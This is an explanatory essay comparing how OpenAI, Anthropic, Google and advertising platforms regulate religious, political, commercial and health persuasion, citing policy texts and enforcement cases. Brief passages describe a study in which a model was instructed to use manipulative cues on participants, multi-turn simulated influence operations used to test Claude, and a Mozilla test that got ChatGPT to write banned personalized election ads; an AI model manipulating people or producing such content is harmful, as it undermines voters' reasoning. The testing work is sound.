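# Whether AI usage policies should treat religious, political, commercial and health persuasion alike

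## What would it mean to treat different kinds of persuasion alike?

Companies that sell access to artificial intelligence publish *usage policies*, which are rules on what customers may do with it. A customer who breaks these rules can lose the account. Most of the prohibitions concern obvious dangers such as weapons, fraud and child abuse. Some concern persuasion, because the language models behind products like OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can write a sermon, a campaign letter or a sales pitch in seconds, and can argue with thousands of people at once. The rules on persuasion differ by subject and from company to company. Whether they should be the same for every subject is partly a question of safety and partly one of fairness between speakers, and answering it requires a few distinctions that people blur in everyday speech.

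### Persuasion and manipulation

*Persuasion* is any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them. The word implies no blame, and applies to a doctor who explains why a patient should take a drug as well as to a con artist. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, uses the term about as broadly. It distinguishes one type, rational persuasion, in which the persuader is open about the goal, offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if those withstand the listener's scrutiny.

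*Manipulation* is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, for example by deceit or by exploiting fear. Coercion is different because it takes options away. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) lists ten everyday tactics, including the guilt trip, peer pressure and gaslighting, and none of them bypasses reasoning completely. Someone being guilt-tripped usually knows what is going on and still deliberates, but less well. A definition that required complete bypassing would include hypnosis and subliminal advertising, at least as films portray them, but miss nearly everything people complain about. Philosophers have not settled what the cases have in common. Some describe manipulation as trickery and others as pressure, and a minority doubts that any single definition will do.

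However a rule against manipulation is worded, a moderator who applies it sometimes has to decide whether the message is true. Making listeners more afraid than the facts warrant damages their reasoning, but plainly telling them a frightening truth may improve it. The encyclopedia entry similarly argues that making people feel guilty about something they plan to do may not be manipulative if the plan is seriously immoral. A moderator can consult epidemiologists about a warning about measles, but believers and unbelievers share no authority they could consult about damnation.

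Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. *Process harm* is the wrong of subverting someone's deliberation, and it occurs even when the attempt fails. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the person changes a belief or an action in a way that is bad for them. A lie told to win a convert and a lie told to sell a blender are alike in process harm, but their outcomes may be very different.

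### Four kinds of persuasion, four chatbots

Religious persuasion, or *proselytizing*, means trying to get someone to join a religion or leave the one they have, so a humanist society that argues people out of church is proselytizing too. A convert may adopt beliefs that no experiment can settle, join a community, take on duties and sometimes break with family.

Political persuasion is meant to win a vote or shape a view on policy. Individuals give up almost nothing by agreeing, but the result binds everyone, including people who never heard the message. Commercial persuasion is meant to sell something. The buyer usually knows the price in advance and can often return the goods, and the persuader profits directly from the sale. Health persuasion is meant to influence a decision about the listener's own body or a child's. Evidence normally exists, but few listeners can assess it without help,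 and other people share the consequences when a disease is contagious.

These categories overlap. Buying a supplement is also a health decision, and a sermon on an abortion referendum is both religious and political. OpenAI has had to separate health from political persuasion in the advertising it sells inside ChatGPT. Its *Ad policies* (2026) allow disease-awareness campaigns by approved health advertisers, but only "without policy advocacy".

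Suppose four organisations build chatbots on the same model. A church uses its chatbot to invite neighbours to convert, a campaign seeks votes on a ballot measure, a shop sells a supplement, and a clinic urges people to get vaccinated. All four chatbots use the same technique and tell no lies. Each one writes privately to several thousand local people, tells them that it is an AI and who runs it, asks each person what they care about, picks arguments to fit the answers, and finishes by asking for a commitment.

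One feature of this technique is *scaled messaging*, which means producing or sending persuasive messages in bulk or automatically. Another is *targeting*, which means choosing who receives a message, or adapting the message, based on personal traits such as faith, health or political opinion. All four chatbots do both, since people often reveal such traits when they say what they care about.

Treating religious, political, commercial and health persuasion alike could mean that an AI company that allows one must allow the others. Companies already differ on political campaigning. OpenAI bans public-facing campaign chatbots, whereas Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* lists creating campaign content among the legitimate requests its model should fulfil.

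The set-up resembles a real experiment. Akbulut and colleagues tested one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. Participants rated their belief on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed the topic with the model for at least five turns, rated it again, and then chose whether to make commitments with real consequences, including monetary ones. Some talked to a model instructed to use manipulative cues. Others talked to a model that had the same sort of hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive, and a control group turned over information cards instead. Unlike the model in the experiment, the four chatbots declare their goals. The experiment also did not cover religion.

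Each chatbot also has rivals. Another faith, or an atheist group, may try to win over the same neighbours. The ballot measure has opponents, a consumer group may warn that the supplement does nothing, and activists may campaign against the vaccine. Comparing the church with the Yes campaign is therefore different from comparing the Yes and No campaigns, and a company can be even-handed in one comparison but not the other.

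### Subject, viewpoint and conduct

A *content-neutral rule* applies whatever the message is about. For example, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars customers from misleading people with fake personas or with bots that claim to be human, whether they are promoting a religion or a product. This is also a *conduct rule*, meaning a content-neutral rule against persuading people through deceit, concealment, impersonation or exploitation. A cap of a thousand messages a day for every customer would be content-neutral but not a conduct rule, because sending more messages than that doesn't in itself deceive anyone.

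A *content-specific rule* applies only to messages on a named subject, such as elections or medicine. For example, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid customers from using its services for political campaigning or lobbying. OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines such campaigning as messaging at scale that openly or implicitly advocates for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure.

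A *viewpoint-based rule* favours one position on a subject over its rivals. The term does not by itself imply that the rule is bad. For example, under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, a model must refuse to write a pamphlet recruiting young people to ISIS but may produce material that discourages them from joining. Few readers will object to this rule, although it allows help for only one side.

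*Viewpoint neutrality* means treating rival positions on the same subject alike. Philosophers dispute how far anyone can achieve it, but it is certainly compatible with content-specific rules. For example, OpenAI's ban on campaigning applies to both the Yes and No campaigns in a referendum, so it favours neither, but it still singles out politics because it doesn't cover commercial persuasion.

The US Supreme Court distinguished between singling out a subject and favouring a viewpoint in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a case about roadside signs. An Arizona town let residents put up ideological signs of up to 20 square feet for as long as they liked. Election signs could be up to 32 square feet, but only during election season. Signs directing people to a church service or similar event could be no larger than six square feet and had to come down within an hour of the event's end. The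 town argued that its rules favoured no viewpoint. Justice Clarence Thomas replied for the Court that a ban on sound trucks only for political speech would be "content-based" even if it treated all political opinions alike. The Court's term also covers viewpoint-based rules, which it considers a worse variety. The case concerned a government, but the distinction works equally well for a company's rules.

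A rule's choice of subject can hide a viewpoint. A company might ban chatbots from recruiting people into religions, allow them to argue people out of religion, and call the rule neutral on religion. Believers would have reason to disagree, so a definition of proselytizing has to cover persuading people to leave a religion as well as to join one.

### Three places where a rule can sit

AI companies make rules about persuasion in at least three places. Whether OpenAI bans political persuasion, for example, depends on which of its documents one reads.

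The usage policy governs what customers may do with a model and with the text it produces. The company enforces it against accounts. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to warn, throttle, suspend or cut off a customer. On OpenAI's campaigning page, whether a text is acceptable can depend on how it is used. Campaign staff may get help with a speech that a person will deliver. They may not generate messages for different segments of voters, even if a human reviews each one before it goes out, or use the model to work out which voter should receive which message.

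A separate set of rules, OpenAI's Model Spec, covers how the model itself should respond to users. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the specification describes the model, not the entire product, and that the usage policies complement it. The specification largely permits political persuasion. If asked for a persuasive speech on why Candidate X is the best choice, the model should write one, but it should decline to tailor political persuasion to its target. In one of OpenAI's worked examples, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says he is leaning towards Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. The model should give him relevant information and the general case for the other candidate, but no appeal built around his own circumstances, because otherwise anyone could get round the rule by posing as the person they hope to manipulate. That text dates from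 October 2025, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to this rule in the August 2026 revision.

A model has only the current conversation to go on, and OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely has information about the user's full situation or what will happen to its output. A request for one speech looks the same whether the user means to read it at a town hall or paste it into ten thousand emails. A limit on volume therefore suits a usage policy, which the company can enforce by monitoring an account's activity over weeks. A limit on tailoring can go into the model, because the request usually shows whether the user wants a tailored message.

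OpenAI sells advertising space in ChatGPT, but its ad policies prohibit advertisements for or against a candidate, a party or a public policy. A political speech that the model would write for anyone who asked therefore cannot run as an advertisement. The company also refuses advertisements from government bodies, including public service announcements. A city health department cannot buy space to urge vaccination, while a private health advertiser in the United States can at least apply. Stricter rules for advertisements than for a writing tool might be justified because the company takes money to show people messages they did not ask for, sometimes in the middle of a private conversation.

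The usage policy comes first for the four chatbots because it determines whether they are allowed. The rules on model behaviour then shape what they say. Advertising rules matter only if the church, campaign, shop or clinic pays to attract users.

### Identical rules or the same reasons

"Treat them alike" can mean that the church, the campaign, the shop and the clinic all face the same rules. Such rules are easy to state, anyone can check whether the company has followed them, and no employee has to decide what counts as religion.

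The same rule can affect different kinds of persuasion very unequally. Suppose a company forbids every chatbot to make claims without published evidence. A clinic's chatbot would hardly be affected, while a shop's would have to drop some of its advertising copy. A campaign's chatbot could say little about what a ballot measure would do, since nobody has tried it yet, and a church's could not say that Christ rose from the dead.

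The other meaning is that the company applies the same reasons to everyone and lets the rules differ where the facts do. If the reason is that people need more protection when a mistake is hard to undo, a company might demand more of a chatbot that recommends an irreversible medical procedure than of one that sells a returnable toaster. It would still have treated the two alike, because it applied the same reason to both. Process harm favours one rule against deceit for everybody, since deceit subverts a person's reasoning on any subject. Outcome harm, which comes from the consequences of being persuaded, varies with the subject, and people who want separate rules usually start from it.

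Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company's model should act and why, describes a related trade-off: judgment can adapt to new situations where fixed rules cannot, but it is somewhat less predictable and harder for others to evaluate. A company that relies on shared reasons faces a similar trade-off. It has more room to be sensible, but also more room to favour its allies, because someone has to decide which facts count.

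The company can partly guard against this by stating its reason without naming the subject, then checking where else the reason applies. OpenAI says its limits on campaigning are meant to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". That reason isn't specific to elections, since people who receive conversion messages from a chatbot may also need time to adapt, and so may the shop's customers. OpenAI could reply that an election happens on a fixed date and is hard to rerun, whereas a convert can leave and a customer can stop buying. Someone who has watched a relative try to leave a strict religious community might dispute the claim about converts. This factual disagreement would never come up if the rules were identical.

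## What do AI companies' usage policies say about each kind?

OpenAI bans one of the four chatbots, the campaign's, because of its subject, and applies only its general rules to the other three. Anthropic allows all four if they are honest, although its rules on medical advice restrict the clinic's. Neither company has a rule about proselytizing. Both rewrote their policies in the autumn of 2026, and the new versions took effect eight days apart in November.

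### OpenAI's ban on campaigning

OpenAI forbids "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". Demobilization means discouraging people from voting. The ban is in a list with fraud, spam and academic dishonesty, under a statement that customers may not use OpenAI's services to manipulate or deceive people or to exploit their vulnerabilities. The list appears to treat campaigning as a kind of manipulation, but an honest leaflet doesn't manipulate anyone, and OpenAI doesn't give manipulation as its reason when it explains the ban.

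Because OpenAI limits the ban to messaging at scale, campaigns may use its models for staff memos, event logistics and summaries of polls. They may not use the models to produce or automatically send campaign emails, texts, robocalls, comments or personalized advertisements, or connect the output to a distribution tool. OpenAI suggests that campaigns ask whether they are setting up a workflow that creates or adapts messages at scale, or that automates sending them. The restriction applies to everyone, including volunteers with no link to the campaign.

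OpenAI's definition of campaigning leaves out some political persuasion. A chatbot that tries to turn people into socialists, or to convince them that abortion is murder, need not mention a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. Implied advocacy counts as campaigning, so the abortion chatbot would be hard to defend in a state about to vote on the subject. At other times, the ban doesn't seem to cover a political movement recruiting people to its worldview, the kind of political persuasion most like proselytizing, unless OpenAI considers this lobbying. The help page doesn't define the term.

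OpenAI's reason for the ban has changed. *How OpenAI is approaching 2024 worldwide elections* (OpenAI, January 2024) said the company was still working to understand how effective its tools might be for "personalized persuasion". Until it knew more, it did not allow anyone to build applications for campaigning or lobbying. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company is keeping the ban while the public, policymakers, campaigns and companies develop norms for AI in politics. This matches the aim given on the help page, which is to give society time to adapt.

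Experiments that measure how well personalized AI messages persuade could in principle resolve the uncertainty OpenAI gave as its reason in 2024. They can't resolve its present reason, because they can't show that a society has finished developing its norms, and OpenAI hasn't published a test for when that will have happened. Both reasons also apply outside elections. A company that doesn't know how well its model can personalize a campaign message also doesn't know how well it can personalize a sermon.

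OpenAI used to restrict scaled messaging regardless of content. In February 2021, according to the policy's changelog, it clarified that developers could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts, a restriction that applied to a bakery as much as to a senator. The current policy lets a bakery send personalized messages in bulk but prohibits a senator's campaign from doing so. The present clause on campaigning already appears in a copy of the policy printed in October 2025, so OpenAI has kept it through the revisions since.

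Commercial persuasion must follow the rules against deceit, fraud, scams, spam and impersonation, and customers may not use the services for real-money gambling. For health, OpenAI requires a licensed professional's "appropriate involvement" in any tool giving people tailored advice that legally requires a licence. It has no separate clause on false health information. An activist who sincerely believes that a vaccine causes infertility, and builds a chatbot to warn others, is mistaken but may not be deceiving anyone in the ordinary sense.

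OpenAI's policy does not mention religion. Its general rules still apply to religious persuasion, including bans on exploiting vulnerabilities and on interfering with people's exercise of human rights, which presumably include the freedom to keep or change one's faith. Readers can only infer from the omission that OpenAI permits automated proselytizing. The company has explained why it restricts campaigning, but those explanations do not discuss religion. It may have considered missionary chatbots and seen no danger in them, or nobody may have raised the matter.

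OpenAI also reserves the right to exempt partners from some restrictions case by case, and gives an example involving national security. If it exempted one side in a referendum, its ban on campaigning would no longer be viewpoint-neutral, even if the published wording was.

### How Anthropic dropped its campaign ban

Anthropic began with a ban much like OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) lists political campaigning and lobbying among the uses forbidden to businesses, with targeted campaigns to influence elections or referendums as the main example. *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) attributes the company's "cautious approach" to politics to generative AI being relatively new.

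In June 2024 Anthropic extended the ban to all users and made it much broader, prohibiting any use of its products to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". Read literally, this stopped a student from asking for an essay in favour of a higher minimum wage but not for a tract in favour of Islam, because religion appeared in the policy only as a trait protected from discrimination and in a clause on biometric data. That wording separated politics from religion more sharply than OpenAI's current policy does.

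According to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*, Anthropic replaced its blanket prohibitions in 2025 with narrower ones on deceptive or disruptive uses, after users complained that the old rules obstructed legitimate research and writing. It kept one restriction that could apply to an honest campaigner, a ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Under this version, a campaigner could produce a truthful leaflet for the whole town but could not adapt it to each voter's profile.

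Anthropic removed that clause on targeting from the next version of its policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026, nine days after the US midterm elections. Rijo (2026) reported the removal in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, an article for a marketing news site that compared the old and new texts. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. Removing this clause changes the rules themselves, because customers may now do something that the policy used to forbid.

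Anthropic still places some limits on targeting. It bars customers from collecting private information such as health data without permission, and from using biometric data to infer people's political opinions or religious beliefs. A campaign or church can therefore adapt its arguments to what people choose to tell it, but it cannot infer their beliefs from their faces.

Anthropic's current policy addresses persuasion mainly in a new section on deceptive campaigns. The company had caught private companies, state-run media and official propaganda departments using Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites. It gathered its rules against this from several sections into one that covers any deceptive activity, "whether political or commercial". The section forbids fake personas and organisations, fake reviews, hidden sponsorship of messages meant to sway public opinion, and networks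 of websites that appear independent but share a common source.

Religious deception presumably also counts, because it falls under "any kind", though Anthropic's wording mentions only politics and commerce. If a church used Claude to run a bereavement support group that posed as independent and steered its members towards baptism, it would break the rule just as a drug company running a fake patient group would.

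Anthropic's usage policy has a separate section on democratic processes, so it isn't wholly content-neutral. Most of that section repeats the bans on deceit and intimidation, with elections as the example. One clause seems to go further by forbidding anyone to conceal the artificial origin of automated calls or messages sent at scale to voters or officials. On other subjects, a chatbot must disclose that it is an AI and nobody may pass a bot off as human, but a mass letter isn't a chatbot and can be sent without pretending that a human wrote it. Anthropic would therefore probably allow ten thousand unlabelled letters inviting people to Mass, but might not allow the same number to voters, depending on whether it counts a missing label as concealment.

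Customers may not create or spread false or misleading information on medical, health or science issues, and the rule has no exception for sincere belief. A preacher who uses Claude to tell diabetics that prayer can replace insulin would break this rule, but no comparable rule forbids telling them that prayer will get them into heaven.

Anthropic's rules on commerce have also moved from naming trades to describing practices. The 2024 policy barred customers from promoting payday loans that exploit vulnerable people or engaging in multi-level marketing, where sellers earn money by recruiting other sellers. In the current policy, Anthropic lists pyramid schemes and predatory lending as examples of practices that exploit people, and states that its prohibitions do not categorically exclude any industry or line of business.

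### Google and other developers

Google does not ban campaigning either. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers politics and health in a single clause, which prohibits misleading claims about democratic processes or harmful health practices only when they are made "in order to deceive". Similar wording covers impersonation, false claims of expertise, and passing off AI output as purely human work. The sincere activist with the infertility warning probably wouldn't violate Google's clause or OpenAI's policy, but would probably violate Anthropic's.

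| Company | Political | Commercial | Health | Religious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans scaled campaign messaging and campaign chatbots, however honest; bans lobbying | Bans deceit, fraud, scams and spam | Requires a licensed professional's involvement in tailored advice that needs a licence | No rule by name; general rules on manipulation and exploitation apply (inference) |
| Anthropic | Allows honest campaigning; bans deceiving voters and suppressing turnout | Bans fake reviews, deceptive products, spam and exploitative practices | Bans false health information; requires qualified review of personal medical recommendations | No rule on religious persuasion; general rules on deceit and exploitation apply (inference) |
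| Google | Has no campaign ban; bans deceptive claims about democratic processes | Bans fraud, scams and spam | Bans deceptive claims about harmful health practices, and false claims of expertise | No rule by name; general rules on deceit apply (inference) |

Midjourney, which makes an image generator, has a policy closer to OpenAI's. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes a Midjourney clause against generating images for political campaigns, alongside general bans on images meant to deceive or defraud.

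Rules about conduct depend on words like "misleading", which somebody at the company has to interpret, even though they look fairer than rules about subjects. *That Violates My Policies* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi, 2025) examined eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, using international human rights law as a benchmark. It found that restrictions on disinformation were generally vague and not tied to any explicitly defined aim. The review predates the 2026 rewrites. Anthropic's new section addresses part of the criticism with concrete examples such as fake reviews, but its clause on "false or misleading information in political and electoral contexts" also covers claims about policies, which partisans often accuse each other of misrepresenting. OpenAI's ban on campaigning is cruder, but a moderator can apply it without deciding who is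 right about a tax.

### The four chatbots under both policies

All four chatbots send private messages to several thousand people, and both OpenAI and Anthropic forbid spam without defining it. All four may break that rule if the recipients never asked to hear from the church, campaign, shop or clinic. This comparison therefore assumes that everyone on the list signed up. The chatbots also say that they are AI and name their operators, which satisfies Anthropic's disclosure rule and avoids breaking either company's rules on impersonation.

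The tailoring is riskier. OpenAI bars customers from classifying individuals by personal traits, including by inferring sensitive attributes. If a woman tells the church's chatbot that she used to be a Catholic, the chatbot has inferred nothing. If it works out from her remarks that she is a lapsed believer and picks its arguments accordingly, the clause may well apply. If it also guesses that she is recently widowed and plays on her loneliness, the church is exploiting a vulnerability. The clinic runs a similar risk when its chatbot guesses that someone is pregnant. The clause doesn't mention a subject, but it restricts the church and the clinic more than the shop, because faith and health are more sensitive than a taste for vitamins.

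The campaign's chatbot violates OpenAI's policy in three ways. It is a public-facing campaign chatbot, it automates outreach to voters, and it individualizes its messages. Telling the truth and disclosing the sponsor don't change this. Anthropic's current policy allows the same chatbot, provided that what it tells voters about the measure isn't false or misleading. Anthropic's 2023 and 2024 policies would have prohibited it, and the 2025 policy probably would have too, because the chatbot tailors its arguments to what each voter reveals.

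Neither company objects to the shop's chatbot making an honest sales pitch. But if the chatbot recommends the supplement to a customer as a treatment for her sore knees, it is probably making what Anthropic calls a high-risk recommendation, which a qualified person must review before she receives it. If the chatbot only offers general education about nutrition, an exemption for wellness content applies. Oddly, this gives the shop a reason to keep its health claims vague.

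The clinic has the best evidence of the four but may have the most work to do to comply with Anthropic's policy. OpenAI requires only appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, and the clinic employs several. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review each personal medical recommendation before delivery, which the clinic could hardly do in live conversations with thousands of people. The clinic could have the chatbot explain how the vaccine works without applying this to anyone's circumstances, but it would lose the tailoring that the other three chatbots keep. It might also argue that the chatbot merely carries out its doctors' decision to recommend the vaccine to every adult, since Anthropic exempts fixed rules that leave the model no judgment about the individual. The policy doesn't make clear whether that exemption still applies when the model chooses different arguments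 for different patients.

Both policies allow the church's chatbot as long as it avoids the guesswork about widows. It can tailor its case to each neighbour and ask for a commitment at the end, and no professional has to review what it tells them. But under OpenAI's rules it counts as a campaign chatbot if it urges people to vote against an abortion measure, and under Anthropic's, promising that baptism cures cancer counts as spreading false health information.

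Anthropic and OpenAI treat most of the chatbots' rivals like the chatbots themselves. The No campaign gets the same treatment as the Yes campaign, and an atheist group the same as the church. Vaccination is an exception under Anthropic's policy, which bans false health information. The ban is neutral as written, but it helps the clinic, because activists whose case against vaccination rests on false claims lose most of their material while the clinic loses little. OpenAI's policy has no such ban, so the activists can say more there, at least if they believe what they say.

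### Enforcement

The best-known case is Dean.Bot, a chatbot that the start-up Delphi built for a political action committee supporting Dean Phillips, a congressman who was challenging Joe Biden for the Democratic presidential nomination. The bot answered voters' questions in imitation of Phillips, and its operators disclosed that it was an AI. In January 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had suspended Delphi. OpenAI said that the developer had knowingly broken its rules against political campaigning and against impersonating someone without consent. A conduct rule such as the one against impersonation might have been enough to remove Dean.Bot, but the disclosure made that charge weaker than the campaigning charge, which applied whether or not any voter was fooled.

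OpenAI was less successful at stopping ordinary users. When the Mozilla Foundation tested the ban with a standard ChatGPT subscription, it obtained personalized advertisements relevant to the US election, written for various types of voter, in about five minutes. It concluded that OpenAI was not enforcing its policy. The test shows that the model did not refuse, but it is weaker evidence about what OpenAI would do to an account that produced thousands of these advertisements, because OpenAI can suspend accounts without relying on the model to refuse, as it did with Delphi.

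Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful election-related requests and 300 legitimate ones, including requests for campaign content. The company's model Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. A rule against deception is harder to enforce when the deceit is spread over many innocent-looking requests. In simulated influence operations, where a user works towards a deceptive campaign over several turns, Opus responded appropriately in 94% of cases and Sonnet in 90%.

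Violations seem rare in everyday use. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations from a single week contained requests that broke the company's election rules. That is five conversations at most, too few to support much of a conclusion. The accompanying usage figures cover Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app, whereas a campaign running its own chatbot would normally connect to the model through the developer platform.

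Anthropic has also given itself more freedom to penalize customers. Rijo points out that the 2025 policy let the company restrict customers if it learned that they had broken the rules, while under the new one it only needs to suspect a violation. The new policy also adds warnings to the list of possible penalties. The lower threshold helps against networks of fake accounts, whose operators seldom leave proof, but it also means that an honest campaign or church can lose access because its bulk messages resemble those of a deceptive operation.

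## How do advertising platforms sort the same subjects?

OpenAI has no usage rule about religion, so a church may use the company's models to write invitations to its neighbours. But OpenAI's advertising rules prevent the church from paying to show those invitations in ChatGPT. Advertising platforms made rules about persuasion long before chatbots became common, and they separate faith, politics, medicine and ordinary goods differently from AI companies and from one another.

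### Advertisements in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads appear below the model's answers on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan, and do not influence what the model writes.

OpenAI's advertising policy of 20 November 2026 bars political advocacy and any advertisement that "meaningfully references sensitive social issues". OpenAI's list of these issues includes religion, abortion, immigration, race and gender identity. The rule plainly covers both an invitation to convert and an atheist group's invitation to give up religion, so it is neutral between them. An advertisement for a carol concert or a study Bible is harder to classify. The rule appears in a paragraph on exploiting or sensationalizing contested issues, so OpenAI may have been thinking of advertisers who stir up quarrels, but the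 wording also covers a parish that advertises politely.

OpenAI is more open to medical advertising. It vets American health advertisers one at a time and may accept hospitals, dental services, medical tests and dietary supplements. The shop has the easiest path of the four organisations with chatbots, because it may not need this vetting if major retailers sell its supplement and the advertisement makes no medical claim. The clinic can apply if it is private. OpenAI rejects the campaign and the church. Its advertising policy groups religion with politics, whereas its usage policy separates politics from the other three subjects.

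Separate rules determine which conversations may carry advertisements. OpenAI keeps them out of conversations it calls "brand-unsafe", where an advertiser might be embarrassed to appear, including those involving political persuasion. It also keeps them out of conversations where the user is vulnerable, for example because of illness, grief or loneliness. Advertisements are therefore excluded from conversations about both campaign speeches and cancer diagnoses, but to protect the advertiser in the first case and the user in the second. No placement rule names religion. A question about the doctrine of the Trinity could presumably carry an advertisement, while a user in anguish over leaving a church would probably count as emotionally vulnerable.

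In April 2026 OpenAI stopped blocking advertisements by default beside medical, legal and financial advice. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* describes a test in which the analytics firm SE Ranking collected answers to 50,006 commercial prompts in July. Advertisements appeared on 28.69% of the healthcare prompts, slightly above the overall rate of 25.94%. The prompts were shopping queries, so the test doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise about personal health conversations. Under the current rules, OpenAI treats a user comparing dental plans differently from one describing a tumour, although both are asking about health.

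### What other platforms will sell

Several platforms refuse all political advertising. TikTok's *Politics, Governments, and Elections*, last updated in October 2025, lets users post about politics, but nobody may pay to promote those posts and creators may not be paid to make them. TikTok says only that political advertisements don't fit "the TikTok experience". LinkedIn's ban covers advertisements about laws and regulations as well as candidates, according to a text of 18 November 2025 quoted in ConductAtlas' *Political Ads Broadly Prohibited*. Microsoft's *Political advertising* sets a similar ban for Monetize, the company's marketplace for publishers' advertising space, and also rules out "hot button" issues there.

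Pinterest has banned campaign advertisements since 2018. *Pinterest expands definition of prohibited political advertisement* (Duong, 2025) reports that the company widened the ban in October 2025 to advertisements likely to influence voting in the European Union, apparently as a defensive response to a new EU regulation.

Meta places conditions on political and social-issue advertising. Its *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*, which includes a change from June 2026, requires advertisers in designated countries to obtain authorization and name whoever paid. They must also disclose realistic images, video or audio made with another company's generative AI to show something that never happened. In the EU, the only political or social-issue ads Meta accepts are those from election authorities giving practical information about voting. Because the conditions cover "any social issue",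 a church would probably need authorization to advertise against abortion, but not to advertise its Easter service.

Google and X sell political advertising too. Google's *Political content* requires advertisers in some regions to verify their identity before running election advertisements and restricts political advertising in other regions. X certifies advertisers for political campaigning in the United States.

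A platform that bans political advertising may still let some through. Fortune (2024) reported on a test by the campaign group Global Witness, which submitted eight advertisements containing election misinformation shortly before the US presidential election. TikTok approved four despite its ban, while Facebook, which sells political advertising, approved one. TikTok said the four had passed only the first stage of moderation. Eight advertisements are too few to rank the platforms, but the test shows that a simple rule about subject matter isn't necessarily easy to enforce.

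Rules specifically about religious advertising are less common. Amazon's comes closest to a ban on proselytizing. Its undated page *5.0 Prohibited Content* forbids religious advocacy, which it defines as "either advocating or demeaning any religion". Amazon repeats the ban in the rules for its ad server, a system for delivering campaigns across many sites and screens. The definition isn't quite even-handed, because a church can't urge people to join, while an atheist group that calmly argues there is no God isn't advocating a religion and may not be demeaning one.

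Amazon's staff have misapplied this rule. In 2019, staff told several sellers that they could not advertise products related to a specific religion at all, according to Faithwire's *Amazon Suspends Christian Clothing Business From Running Ads With Religious Content* (2019). Decision Magazine reported that one seller heard the restriction could extend to crosses and Bibles. Amazon then said that the staff had been wrong, its policy had not changed and it was retraining them. The policy allowed an advertisement to refer to a religion without advocating it, but the staff had treated references as advocacy. OpenAI's moderators must make a similar judgment when they decide whether a reference is "meaningful", though OpenAI can reject an advertisement that advocates nothing.

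Match2One, a small service for buying advertising space, has the most explicit rule. Its *Limited Content* states that religious advertising may not try to change or convert a person's beliefs, which would also cover the atheist group. A place of worship may advertise a specific event but not itself.

Other platforms mainly protect believers from insult. TikTok's *Politics, Religion, and Culture*, a policy from July 2024, banned all political content but banned religious content only if it was disrespectful. Meta's *Inflammatory content* forbids advertisements that portray a religious group as a threat to other people's safety. Neither rule would stop a missionary society from running respectful advertisements. Microsoft's *Restricted content* lists religion as a restricted subject, but it also lists food products and travel, so inclusion doesn't imply much suspicion.

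Platforms tend to require advance approval for medical advertising. Microsoft has required it of online pharmacies and advertisers of prescription drugs since January 2026, according to PPC News Feed's *Microsoft Ads Policy Updates for January 2026* (2026). ConductAtlas' *Prior Authorization Requirement for Restricted Categories* describes a similar rule at LinkedIn for medicines, pharmacies and telehealth. This approach depends on outside institutions that license pharmacies and approve drugs for particular uses. Missionaries have no equivalent licence. Meta can check who is paying for a campaign advertisement, but not whether the candidate is competent. A platform with concerns about religious advertising therefore has few options between allowing it and banning it.

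Platforms differ on government health campaigns. TikTok's *Government Agency Advertisers*, dated April 2025, lets official bodies promote programmes such as COVID-19 boosters if they work through a sales representative, so a city health department that OpenAI turns away could urge vaccination on TikTok. Platforms disagree least about ordinary goods. A seller of blenders must describe them honestly, but on most platforms needs no special permission.

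### Choosing the audience

Platforms agree much more about targeting than about which advertisements to accept. X's *Targeting of Sensitive Categories* forbids advertisers to select people by health, religious or philosophical belief, or political affiliation. ConductAtlas reports comparable bans at LinkedIn and Snapchat. Pinterest's *Advertising guidelines* also prohibit proxies, such as an interest that closely tracks a person's faith. OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms*, published on 10 November 2026, allow advertisers to upload lists of their own customers, including who bought running shoes, but not data on religious beliefs, political opinions or health. These rules put faith, politics and health in one group and ordinary shopping in another, much as European data protection law does.

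Google's rule depends on what an advertiser is promoting. PPC Land's *Google tightens Demand Gen and Discovery ad serving for sensitive categories* counts 21 sensitive categories, including religious beliefs, political affiliation and health. According to Google's *Restricted targeting in Personalized advertising*, advertisers promoting anything in these categories cannot use "advertiser-curated audiences", such as lists of customers or website visitors, or groups of strangers who resemble existing customers. They can still choose from audiences that Google has assembled without sensitive information.

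A church therefore can't upload its own mailing list to Google to reach people who once asked about baptism. ChurchTechToday, a publication for churches, notes that the restriction also covers religious schools and religious products. The campaign and the clinic can't use these tools either, and neither, probably, can the shop if its supplement counts as a health product. A shop selling toasters can still show ads on other websites to a customer who hesitated to buy.

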